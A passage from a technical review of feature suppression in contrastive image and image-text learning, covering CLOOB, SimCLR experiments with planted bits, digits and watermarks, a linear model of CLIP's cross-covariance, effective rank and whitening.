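Fürst and colleagues did not test CLOOB at the scale of the original CLIP, because OpenAI had not released its 400 million pairs and the group lacked the computing power for datasets of that size. The gain may not carry over to that scale, since saturation is most severe in small batches and CLOOB was trained with batches of 512 and 1,024 pairs, compared with CLIP's 32,768. CLOOB's advantage on ImageNet was larger after training on Conceptual Captions, with the smaller batch, than after training on YFCC, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

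The standard loss has meanwhile continued to work at large scale. *open clip* reports that a model the OpenCLIP project trained on LAION-400M, a public dataset as large as OpenAI's, reached 62.9% on ImageNet, close to the 63.2% of OpenAI's own model. The same type of model reached 66.6% when trained on the two billion pairs of LAION-2B. The extra data raised accuracy by 3.7 points with no change to the loss, which matches CLOOB's gain on Conceptual Captions. This doesn't show that models trained on more data neglect fewer features, but developers who wanted higher accuracy had little reason to change the method.

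CLOOB has been used in fields with less data. Its developers had written that medical and biological images were unexplored territory for the method, and researchers soon tried both. The institute that developed CLOOB also built CLOOME, which learns to match microscope images of cells with the chemical structures of the compounds applied to them, so that a user can search a database of images with a molecule. In a comparison on retinal scans, CLOOB reached a top-1 accuracy of 11.36%, against 10.51% for CLIP. These experiments measure how well a model finds the right match, so they do not resolve the question of neglected features.

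Saturation is still an active problem in 2026. Liu and colleagues' results with Long-CLIP fit the analysis behind CLOOB, but they addressed the problem by modifying the loss, without an associative memory. Later work has thus supported CLOOB's diagnosis of the loss more than its case for covariance, which still hasn't been tested against CLIP on hundreds of millions of pairs or on features known in advance to be neglected.

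## Random bits and digits planted in images

Researchers had already run the kind of test that CLOOB lacks on models that learn from images alone. They planted a feature in the images, so they knew which feature was competing with the rest of the picture.

Most of these experiments use SimCLR, a method that Google researchers published in 2020. SimCLR makes two randomly altered views of each image, for instance by cropping it and shifting its colours, and trains an encoder to match them. The loss is InfoNCE, with the second view in place of the caption and views of other images as negatives. A small network called the projection head turns the encoder's output into the embeddings used to compute the loss. Researchers discard the head after training and fit linear probes to the encoder's output.

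The alterations determine which features the two views share. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so colour alone can identify the pair. SimCLR learns much poorer representations without the random colour shifts.

### Random bits in extra channels

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) planted a feature that none of the image alterations changed. They drew a random integer for each image, wrote it in binary, and added one channel per binary digit to the usual colour channels. Each extra channel had the same value at every pixel. Both views of an image carried the same integer, which was unrelated to the picture.

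They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each time, a few bits were enough to lower the accuracy of linear probes for the image's class. On CIFAR-10, with fewer than 15 bits, accuracy fell to the level of an encoder that ignores the colour channels. Changing the batch size or the contrastive loss, or adding a memory of earlier negatives, did not prevent the collapse. A lower temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy on images without the extra bits.

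The result did not depend on the exact form of InfoNCE. Chen and colleagues also measured a loss that compares the embeddings directly with a target distribution, without a softmax, and it too levelled off after a few bits. BYOL, which uses no negatives, showed the same suppression in a preliminary test. Removing the factor 1 − p from the gradient, as CLOOB does, is therefore unlikely to solve the problem completely.

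A generative model was far less affected. Chen and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder of the same size, which compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. Its probe accuracy barely changed as they added bits, probably because a reconstruction loss covers every pixel and knowing the random integer doesn't reduce the error on the picture.

### How many bits a batch requires

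One bit can at best halve a list of candidates, so the matching task of picking the right partner from a batch of B takes about log₂ B bits. For a batch of 512 that is 9 bits, which is also the highest value InfoNCE's lower bound on mutual information can reach at that batch size.

Suppose an encoder captures only the integer given by n random bits in each image, and places images with different integers far apart. In a batch of B images, an average of (B − 1)/2ⁿ negatives carry the same integer as the true partner, and the model can't distinguish them from it. With 9 bits and a batch of 512, that is about one negative, and the average loss falls from 6.24 to 0.57. All other image features can then reduce the loss by only 9% of its original value. With 15 bits, the remaining loss is about 0.01. SimCLR needs one more bit for the same effect, because each image contributes two views to the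 list of candidates.

A larger batch helps, but each doubling offsets only one more random bit. With 9 random bits and a batch of 32,768, about 64 negatives share the true partner's integer, so matching the integer lowers the loss from 10.4 to only 4.2. Six more random bits would remove most of the remaining loss. Chen and colleagues point out that 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion, which is larger than most datasets.

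Rounding errors can make the problem worse near this limit. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* that the computer then has to subtract two almost equal numbers, and at the low precision common in deep learning, the error can be larger than the remaining signal. Their alternative loss, FlatNCE, has the same gradient as CLOOB's InfoLOOB.

The encoder relies on the random bits because they are much easier to learn than the contents of the photograph. The bit count alone does not explain this, because a photograph contains far more than 9 bits, and an encoder that learned enough of them first would gain little from the integer. The bit count also does not explain why accuracy drops so early. With 5 random bits and a batch of 512, the encoder still needs about 4 bits from the picture, but it can get these from something simple, such as the average colour, without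 learning to recognise objects.

### Digits on photographs and on a shared canvas

Real photographs do not have extra channels, so Chen and colleagues also planted visible features. They copied a handwritten digit onto nine fixed positions in each ImageNet photograph and varied the number of different digit images used across the dataset. As that number grew, a probe became better at classifying the digits and worse at classifying the ImageNet classes. A network trained with ImageNet labels on the same pictures kept its accuracy, so the digits had not made the photographs unrecognizable.

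Another experiment placed two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives the percentage accuracy of linear probes for the small digit.

| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
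| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

Probes for the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. SimCLR still reached about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so the number of objects was not the problem. Cropping may have contributed, since a crop can easily miss a small digit but seldom misses a large one, which makes the large digit the more reliable clue.

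Each canvas used to train and test the probes held a single digit. The encoder failed to read small digits even without a large one to compete with them, because it had never learned to.

### Different encoders with the same minimum loss

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that better optimisation does not necessarily bring the lost feature back. They treat an image as generated from n independent features $z^1$ to $z^n$. An encoder *suppresses* feature j if its embeddings have the same distribution whatever the value of $z^j$. It *distinguishes* j if images with different values of $z^j$ never share an embedding.

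These are two extremes, and an encoder whose embeddings shift slightly with colour meets neither definition. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, use a broader definition, closer to what a linear probe measures. They fix a list of target features and say that suppression occurs if no linear function of the encoder's output reproduces all of them exactly. A feature that the encoder represents only nonlinearly therefore counts as suppressed under their definition, but not under Robinson and colleagues' definition.

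Proposition 1 in Robinson and colleagues' paper concerns the strict definition. For any feature j, one encoder that suppresses j and another that distinguishes it both reach the minimum of the InfoNCE loss. The proof assumes that:

- each feature is spread uniformly over a sphere of the same dimension as the embeddings
- different feature values always produce different images, and the random alterations never make two different images identical
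- the number of negatives goes to infinity
- the encoder can be any measurable function, with no limits from its architecture or training

With infinitely many negatives, and after subtracting constants, the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\,\exp(f(x^+)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau)$$

where x and $x^+$ are two views of one image and $x^-$ is a view of another. The first term is zero if both views have the same embedding. The second is smallest if the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. An encoder that simply outputs one feature, $f(x)=z^k$, achieves both, whichever feature k it is. Choosing k = j gives an encoder that distinguishes j, and choosing any other k gives one that suppresses it. Even the encoder that keeps j drops all the other features.

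The proposition depends mostly on its first assumption. A feature spread over a whole sphere has infinitely many possible values, so it can separate any number of negatives by itself. A feature with ten equally common values carries only 3.3 bits, and an encoder that encodes only that feature cannot reach the minimum loss. The proposition therefore describes a long random integer better than colour. It also does not determine which of the optimal encoders training will find.

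### Lower loss, better colour and worse shape

Robinson and colleagues used Trifeature, a set of 100,000 artificial images. Each image has one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures, and every combination occurs 100 times. They trained 33 encoders with SimCLR in batches of 512, leaving out the alterations that would have changed the colours. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have more accurate probes for colour but less accurate ones for shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss tended to have more accurate probes for the digit but less accurate ones for the content of the photograph.

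The correlation may partly reflect the effect of temperature. The 33 encoders differed in their training temperature and in how similar their negatives were, but Robinson and colleagues computed every loss at τ = 0.5 to compare them. Encoders trained at or near that temperature had an advantage on this measure, and high temperatures also favoured colour.

That effect was a trade-off. At high temperatures, or with easy negatives, encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature, or choosing negatives that resembled the image, improved their representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. Colour is an easy feature, which probes can read well even from an untrained network.

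Proposition 2 offers an explanation. If an image and all its negatives share certain features, such as colour, then any encoder that minimises the loss suppresses those features. The embeddings of red images have to cover the whole sphere, and so do the embeddings of blue images. The distribution of embeddings is then the same for both colours, which is the definition of suppression. Hard negatives come close to this situation because the encoder's current features fail to separate them from the image. They push the encoder towards new features and away from those it already has.

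Other results fit this trade-off less neatly. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (*Learning the Unlearned*, 2024) also trained SimCLR on Trifeature, and their probes for shape reached 66% at τ = 0.1, 81% at 0.25 and 44% at 0.5. The probes for shape did best at the middle temperature, while those for colour stayed at 100% at all three. With the two digits on a canvas, the small digit was still lost at a low temperature, but the other digit had to be larger before this happened.

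### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted a method that would improve the neglected features without sacrificing the others. Implicit feature modification shifts the embeddings during training so as to make each match as hard as possible, within a fixed budget ε. Let v be the embedding of an image, $v^+$ that of its other view and $v_1$ to $v_m$ those of the negatives. The InfoNCE loss ℓ for this image has the derivatives

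$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v^+}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau}\,v,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v_i}=\frac{p_i}{\tau}\,v$$

where p and $p_i$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the true partner and to negative i. The loss therefore rises fastest if the true partner moves directly away from v and every negative moves towards it. These directions stay the same however far the embeddings have moved, so the worst shifts of length ε are

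$$v^+\to v^+-\varepsilon v,\qquad v_i\to v_i+\varepsilon v$$

Since v has length one, the first shift lowers $v\cdot v^+$ by ε and the second raises each $v\cdot v_i$ by ε. The softmax works with similarities divided by τ, known as logits, so the positive logit falls by ε/τ and each negative logit rises by ε/τ:

$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\ln\frac{\exp((v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((v\cdot v^+-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_i\exp((v\cdot v_i+\varepsilon)/\tau)}$$

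Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The change takes two lines of code and adds no computing cost.

The modified loss in effect narrows every gap between a match and a mismatch by 2ε. In the earlier example of the product photographs, the printed names gave a gap of 0.8 and left the gradient at 0.6% of its full size. With ε = 0.1 and the same τ of 0.07, the modified loss raises that to 8.8%. Learning the colour of the pack then lowers the loss by 0.07 instead of 0.004.

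Robinson and colleagues describe the shift as removing the features that the encoder currently uses. To illustrate this, they looked up the training images closest to the shifted embeddings. As ε grew, the closest image for a car's partner became a car with a different pose and colour, and then a different type of vehicle.

In the formula, all the negatives receive the same factor, so their weights relative to each other do not change. For each image, the gradient keeps its direction and only the factor 1 − p becomes larger. As ε grows, 1 − p approaches one and the gradient approaches that of InfoLOOB. Implicit feature modification therefore postpones saturation but, like InfoLOOB, does not direct learning towards the neglected feature.

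### Gains and failures of the remedy

Implicit feature modification with ε = 0.1 raised probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture on Trifeature at all three temperatures that Robinson and colleagues tried. On the photographs with pasted digits, it improved object recognition only slightly, but did not harm digit recognition.

The gains on ordinary images were small. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on ε. In a study of lung scans from 9,180 people, a linear model could predict 62% of the variation in one measure of breathing capacity, up from 57%. Several other outcomes hardly changed. These tests do not show which features improved.

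Zhang and colleagues compared the method, which researchers later applied to CLIP, with plain SimCLR. On Trifeature, it raised accuracy for shape from 81% to 99%. They also tested it on CIFAR-MNIST, where each image has a CIFAR-10 photograph in three channels and a randomly chosen handwritten digit in a fourth. There, accuracy for the photograph's class fell from 29% with SimCLR to 11%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while accuracy for the digit was 99%. Their own multi-stage training method reached 87% for the photograph.

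The difference between the two datasets may arise because handwriting provides more bits of information for identifying an image than colour does. On Trifeature, about 50 of the 511 other images in a batch of 512 share any given image's colour. An encoder that has learned colour can therefore still gain a great deal from learning shape, and requiring a wider gap increases that gain. On CIFAR-MNIST, each image contains a particular piece of handwriting that can identify it almost uniquely, so the encoder can achieve the wider gap by separating the handwriting more strongly.

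Zhang and colleagues also tested feature dropout, which trains a second network to alter the images before they reach the encoder, disrupting the features the encoder relies on. It raised accuracy for the photograph to 78%, but accuracy for the digit fell to 86%, and on Trifeature even accuracy for colour fell from 100% to 78%.

### A watermark in the corner

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a more realistic shortcut. Each CIFAR-10 image was given its own patch of random pixels, 10 pixels wide, in the top left corner. The patch fills about a tenth of the image and contains 300 random numbers, far more than are needed to tell the images in any batch apart. SimCLR's loss fell to near zero soon after training began, but it fell much more slowly without the patch.

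The loss curve shows only that the encoder had solved the matching task. To find out what it had learned, Wang and colleagues put patches on larger sets of photographs and trained linear probes. They compared SimCLR with a masked autoencoder, a generative model that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset | SimCLR, clean | SimCLR, watermarked | Autoencoder, clean | Autoencoder, watermarked |
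|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 70.2 | 10.0 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 31.1 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 15.3 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 8.1 |

With the watermark, SimCLR's accuracy was exactly at chance. When Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild images from SimCLR's output, it recovered the patch and little else. The autoencoder was almost unaffected, much like the variational autoencoder in the experiment with random bits.

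The difference in architecture between the two models does not explain the contrast, because Wang and colleagues' own method uses the same encoder as SimCLR with a different training objective, and its accuracy on STL-10 was 49.8% without the watermark and 52.2% with it. But both alternatives did much worse than SimCLR on clean images. A matching loss can let a model discard most of an image, but it also seems to be good at teaching the model to pick out object classes, as long as the alterations remove the easy clues.

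### From planted features to natural ones

Planting a feature establishes cause and effect because the images are otherwise unchanged. If the encoder then stops representing something else, the added feature must be responsible. Training a network with labels can confirm that the neglected information is still learnable from the images. On this evidence, contrastive training can suppress features, sometimes completely.

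The experiments do not show how often natural images contain a feature strong enough to cause suppression. The planted features were extreme, being easy to detect and often nearly unique to each image. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their datasets are not fully realistic, and *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* notes that the early evidence for suppression came from manipulated inputs. Colour is the best natural example, since SimCLR needs colour shifts to learn well from ordinary photographs.

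In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the effect was much smaller on real images than in a simulation. For the simulation, they generated points from two classes that differ in two coordinates, and added 16 coordinates of noise that help to identify a point but not its class. A classifier that used SimCLR's embeddings was right 58.0% of the time, compared with 85.3% for embeddings from their own loss. On photographs of white blood cells, SimCLR's embeddings gave 98.45% accuracy in recognising the cell type, and theirs gave 99.42%. In a test that distinguished one kind of leukaemia from others in 24 patients, SimCLR classified 16 correctly and their method 18. SimCLR may still have suppressed other features of the cells, but any suppression had little effect on recognising cell type.

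Most planted features, such as random integers, are independent of everything else in the image, whereas natural features are correlated with each other. A green background, for example, makes a cow more likely than a bus. An encoder that relies on the background would therefore still do fairly well on ordinary photographs, and its neglect of the animal would be harder to notice.

Zhang and colleagues resampled CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to make black hair, smiling and gender independent. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, probes on SimCLR's representations predicted these attributes with 84%, 75% and 94% accuracy, respectively, and multistage training added only one to four percentage points. At τ = 0.5, the accuracies were 57%, 63% and 71%. All three attributes improved as the temperature fell, whereas on Robinson and colleagues' artificial images, some features improved while others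 got worse.

These results do not apply directly to CLIP. In SimCLR, any mark that survives the alterations appears in both views and can help match them. In CLIP, a watermark in an image helps only if something in the caption corresponds to it, which rules out many shortcuts. But the usual protection, altering the images, is also harder to apply in CLIP. Shifting an image's colours can weaken the colour shortcut in SimCLR, but in CLIP it would make the caption "a red car" false.

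## A linear model of image-text training

CLIP can use a feature only if images and captions share it. *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data* (Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the consequences in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Both encoders are linear, so each embedding dimension is a weighted sum of input features. The solution shows which features the encoders keep. It also separates neglect caused by saturation from neglect caused by too few dimensions or too little training time, which is hard to do in a real network.

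### The cross-covariance matrix

Let the vector $a_i$ list the features of image i, and $b_i$ those of its caption. The encoders are matrices G and H with r rows each, where r is the number of embedding dimensions. The similarity of image i and caption j is $s_{ij}=(Ga_i)\cdot(Hb_j)$, without scaling to length one. Nakada and colleagues analysed a general class of losses that includes CLIP's. The simplest case is a linear loss, which compares the average similarity of mismatches with that of true pairs and adds a penalty:

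$$L=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(s_{ij}-s_{ii})+\frac{\rho}{2}\|G^TH\|^2$$

Without the penalty, ever larger encoders would lower the loss without limit. The similarities depend on the encoders only through the product $M=G^TH$, since $s_{ij}=a_i^TMb_j$. Collecting terms gives

$$L=-\sum_{k,l}M_{kl}C_{kl}+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{k,l}M_{kl}^2,\qquad C=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)^T$$

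Here C is the cross-covariance matrix, whose entry $C_{kl}$ is the covariance between image feature k and caption feature l. Completing the square turns the loss into

$$L=\frac{\rho}{2}\|M-C/\rho\|^2-\frac{1}{2\rho}\|C\|^2$$

so the best M is the one closest to C/ρ. But M has rank r at most. The singular value decomposition writes C as a sum of terms $c_k u_k v_k^T$, each of which pairs a direction $u_k$ among the image features with a direction $v_k$ among the caption features. The singular value $c_k$, or strength, measures how much the two vary together. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best M keeps the r strongest terms and drops the rest:

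$$G^TH=\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{k=1}^{r}c_k u_k v_k^T$$

A random watermark has no covariance with the captions, so it has zero strength however much it varies. A photographer's name that appears in both the image and the caption has positive strength, whether or not anyone wants the model to learn it. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) analyses training with such shared nuisances.

### Three features and two dimensions

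Suppose every image shows an animal or a vehicle that is red or blue and smooth or rough, with all combinations equally common. Each feature has the value +1 or −1. Captions name the object type in 90% of cases, the colour in 60% and the texture in 20%, independently of each other, and a feature has the value 0 in any caption that leaves it out. The covariance between a feature's value in the image and its value in the caption is the share of captions that mention it. C is diagonal, with strengths of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

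With two embedding dimensions and ρ = 1, the best encoders keep object type and colour, which lowers the loss by (0.81 + 0.36)/2 = 0.585. Keeping object type and texture would lower it by only 0.425. A third dimension would let the encoders keep texture too and lower the loss by another 0.02. In the two-dimensional solution, rough and smooth versions of the same object have identical embeddings, so no probe could tell them apart. If no caption mentioned texture, its strength would be zero and extra dimensions would not help.

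Features that occur together form a joint direction. Suppose two features, a cow and grass, are each present in half the images, agree in 90% of them and appear in 60% of captions, with absence mentioned as often as presence. Their part of C is

$$0.6\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its singular values are 1.08 and 0.12. The larger belongs to the sum of the two features and the smaller to their difference, which is what distinguishes a cow without grass from grass without a cow. An encoder short of dimensions would keep the sum and lose the difference. Contrastive training therefore already favours co-occurrences, even without the retrieval step that CLOOB adds to reinforce them.

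Random mismatches between images and captions weaken every feature by about the same factor, so they don't change how the features rank. Nakada and colleagues proved that the linear model recovers the shared directions given enough data, as long as a fixed share of the pairs is correct. They also trained small nonlinear networks with InfoNCE to match handwritten digits to pictures of clothing, with each digit assigned to one type of garment. They deleted correct pairings and added wrong ones with the same probability. At a probability of 0.1, about half the remaining pairs were wrong, but the networks still chose a matching item 68% of the time. At 0.3, about 79% were wrong and accuracy fell to 16%.

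### Strong features come first

Training time can also decide which features a model has. Consider a single direction of strength c with its own embedding dimension. If both encoders start with the same small weight on it, the product w of the two weights changes under gradient descent with small steps as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=2w(c-\rho w)$$

While w is small, it grows as $e^{2ct}$, so growing by a factor F takes time ln F/(2c), which is inversely proportional to the strength c. The table gives times for ρ = 1 and a starting value of one millionth.

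| Feature | Strength | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to half the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object type | 0.9 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Colour | 0.6 | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| Texture | 0.2 | 17.3 | 30.5 |

Texture takes 4.5 times as long as object type to grow by the same factor, even when it has its own dimension. If training stopped at t = 20, object type and colour would be very close to their final values, while texture would be at 1.5% of its final value. An optimiser that rescales the steps, such as Adam, may narrow the difference.

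With only two dimensions, longer training does not help the model learn texture. Texture would have to share a dimension with object type or colour, which would create false similarities, for example between rough objects and captions containing "red". In the colour dimension, texture's strength of 0.2 increases its weights, but the penalty on those false similarities decreases them at a rate of 0.6.

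### What saturation adds

Given enough dimensions, the linear loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each direction, so learning object type does not change the gradient for texture. The linear model can still neglect features, but it has no counterpart to explaining away.

InfoNCE changes this by weighting the pairs. Nakada and colleagues showed that its gradient, apart from a constant factor, has the same form as that of the linear loss, with C replaced by

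$$C_p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(1-p_i)\,a_ib_i^T-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\,a_ib_j^T$$

$p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to true pair i, averaged over choosing the caption given the image and choosing the image given the caption, and $p_{ij}$ is the same average for a mismatched pair. At the start of training, all these probabilities are 1/n and $C_p$ is almost equal to C. This agrees with *CovMatch* (2025), which derives the linear loss as an approximation to InfoNCE at high temperature. CLIP's temperature starts at 0.07, so the approximation holds only while the similarities differ by much less than 0.07.

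As the model improves, the weights 1 − p shrink. Take a feature that the model does not yet use and that is unrelated to how well it has solved each pair. The mismatches contribute nothing on average, so the feature's strength becomes

$$c\times\text{average of }(1-p_i)$$

If learning object type, colour and other features has raised every p to 0.99, the strength of texture falls from 0.2 to 0.002. Texture would then take a hundred times longer to learn under plain gradient descent, even with an unused dimension available.

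The weights can also change the ranking. Suppose that a fifth of the pairs have captions that mention texture, and that the model has solved all the other pairs but has a p of 0.5 for these. Texture then keeps a strength of 0.1. If the model had solved the other pairs without using colour, the strength of colour would be only 0.06, because most of the captions that mention colour belong to solved pairs. Hard negatives can have the same effect, because they can leave pairs unsolved that only a neglected feature would separate.

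If a feature is missing because the model had too few dimensions or too little training, adding more can restore it, but fixing a saturated loss requires harder negatives or a different loss formula. Real CLIP models can have both problems. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof that the ideal similarity for InfoNCE is the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often an image and a caption occur together than they would by chance. Embeddings with d dimensions cannot reproduce it exactly if the matrix of these values has a rank above d + 1, so nonlinear encoders can also have too few dimensions.

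### Simplicity bias

When a loss has many solutions, the training method determines which one the model reaches. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient descent to find the simpler ones. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied the role of this bias in models that learn from images alone. They used a linear encoder and a loss without a softmax, so the gradient had no factor 1 − p.

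In Xue and colleagues' model, each image has a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of many irrelevant features, such as a grass or forest background. If the embedding has too few dimensions for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights keeps only those with the greatest variance. When the class feature is not among them, this solution drops it, although another encoder with the same training loss retains it. In simulations, gradient descent lost the class feature once an irrelevant feature had greater variance. Xue and colleagues did not prove that gradient descent always finds the smallest weights, so simplicity bias remains a conjectured explanation for larger networks.

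Their second theorem covers the case where almost every image has its own irrelevant feature, and the random alterations disturb the class but leave this feature intact. In that case, the solution with the smallest weights drops the class, however large the embedding is.

Experiments with planted random bits fit both results. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit, a wider network with a larger embedding raised accuracy on the 100 categories from 11.7% to 38.5%. Part of that gain may come from the wider network, since the comparison changed both at once. On handwritten digits with 15 random bits, larger embeddings did not solve the problem. Saturation would also explain this failure, so the result does not show that simplicity bias caused it.

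*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang and Wang, 2025) measures how strongly different CLIP models favour simple functions and relates this to their performance on a range of image classification tasks. The measure describes each model's function as a whole, so it doesn't identify which features the model neglects.

### The order of learning in larger models

Recent theory focuses more on how many dimensions a model uses, and how they are arranged, than on when it learns each feature. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Ren and Li, who found that negatives reduce the imbalance between strong and weak directions in a linear model and help prevent collapse into a few dimensions. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) concerns the number of dimensions that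 image and text share. According to *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, such theory explains why the number of dimensions in use levels off below the size of the embedding. If the encoders are flexible enough and the temperature is optimal, the best solution uses only as many dimensions as the ideal shared representation requires.

The structure of an untrained network also affects which features the model relies on. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) found that image embeddings already reflect a hierarchy of concepts at random initialisation, whereas text embeddings acquire it only through contrastive training. In the linear model, this means that the image encoder starts with larger weights on features that the untrained network already separates, in addition to any advantage those features gain from frequent mention in captions.

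*Sparse CLIP* (2026) observed the process directly in a version of CLIP whose embedding dimensions are easier to interpret. After 1% of training, most dimensions already responded to both images and text, much as they did at the end. They were active about ten times as often as in the finished model, so later training made them more selective. This suggests that shared features form early, but 1% of a long run may be enough time to learn weak features as well as strong ones.

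Models that locate sounds in pictures show more clearly how one signal can block another. In *Whence the Voice?* (2026), when two sources sound at once, the one with the higher initial similarity comes to dominate, and a threshold in the method then suppresses the gradient for the other. The method uses this by finding the dominant source first and the weaker one in a second stage. The threshold makes the competition stronger than in ordinary contrastive training.

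### Effective rank

If a model drops weak directions, counting the directions it uses seems a natural way to detect neglect. Effective rank is a smooth version of that count. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) defines it from the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the embeddings' covariance matrix as

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k\Big),\qquad q_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_l\lambda_l}$$

With m equal eigenvalues and the rest zero, it is exactly m.

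In the example with three features, the image embeddings that keep object type and colour have variances of 0.9 and 0.6, which gives an effective rank of 1.96. Adding texture in a third dimension, with a variance of 0.2, raises the effective rank to 2.60. Filling that dimension instead with random noise of the same variance, unrelated to the captions, also gives 2.60, although the encoder has gained no useful feature. The growing eigenvalue counts that Fürst and colleagues reported for CLOOB could likewise reflect either useful features or noise.

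Trained models also have directions of little apparent use. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, removed the 164 directions with the least variance from the 768-dimensional embeddings of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The right class was still among the model's top five guesses for 91.1% of ImageNet photographs, down from 91.2%. Removing 164 random directions instead lowered this to 89.3%. The images with the largest components in the low-variance directions were mostly placeholders for unavailable pictures. But ImageNet only measures how well a model recognizes object classes, so some of these directions could still hold features that matter for other tasks.

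Spreading embeddings more evenly does not guarantee better matching either. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained CLIP with 30 combinations of image and text encoders. With a standard image encoder, enlarging the text encoder from 37 to 145 million parameters lowered average zero-shot performance from 38.2% to 37.0%. Larger text encoders generally spread the image embeddings more evenly and did not harm linear-probe performance, but they placed matching images and captions further apart. This happened because the text encoder overfitted, and regularising that encoder alone more strongly raised zero-shot performance to 39.3%. Evenness and the distance between matching images and captions together predicted zero-shot performance well, so spread is more informative when measured alongside matching.

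### Whitening

Whitening transforms embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. If embeddings $z$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the whitened embedding is $\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$, whose dimensions are uncorrelated and each have a variance of one. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) applied whitening to CLIP embeddings, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

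Whitening a trained model raises its effective rank to the maximum without adding any information. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) measured an effective rank of 95 for CLIP ViT-L/14, which whitening would raise to 768. Applying the opposite rescaling to the captions keeps all the match scores the same. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) uses this score-preserving form of whitening to compare the dimensions of separately trained models.

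Whitening each side separately changes the scores and could help with features that an encoder represents only weakly, but it can also amplify noise. Ahnouch and Elaachak found that before whitening, the leading directions of the encoders they tested account for about two thirds of an embedding's squared length. After whitening, the 95 leading directions of CLIP ViT-L/14 account for only 95/768 of it, or 12%, and most of the rest comes from directions close to noise.

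Whitening the inputs before training would affect which features a linear model learns. The strengths become correlations, as in canonical correlation analysis, a classical method for relating two sets of variables. In the example, the strengths change from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.95, 0.77 and 0.45. Texture is still the weakest, but it would take about twice as long to learn as object type, instead of 4.5 times as long. For the cow and the grass, the strengths of the sum and the difference change from 1.08 and 0.12 to 0.85 and 0.48, which makes it much easier to learn what distinguishes them.

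The same correction can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a faint printed code has a variance of 0.01 in both images and captions but always matches between them. Whitening compensates for low variance regardless of its cause, so it raises the code's strength from 0.01 to 1, above that of object type.

### Decorrelation losses

Other methods make decorrelation part of the training objective. Barlow Twins, as *Pan-FM* (2026) describes it, computes the correlations between the embedding dimensions of two views. It pushes each dimension's correlation with its counterpart towards one and all other correlations towards zero. VICReg has three terms. One pulls matching embeddings together, another keeps the variance of each dimension from falling too low, and the last penalises covariance between different dimensions:

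$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Cov}_{jk}^2$$

*FairSSL* (2025) applies these terms across two types of data, with one encoder for each. These losses discourage redundancy between dimensions, whereas CLOOB uses covariance to reinforce features that occur together.

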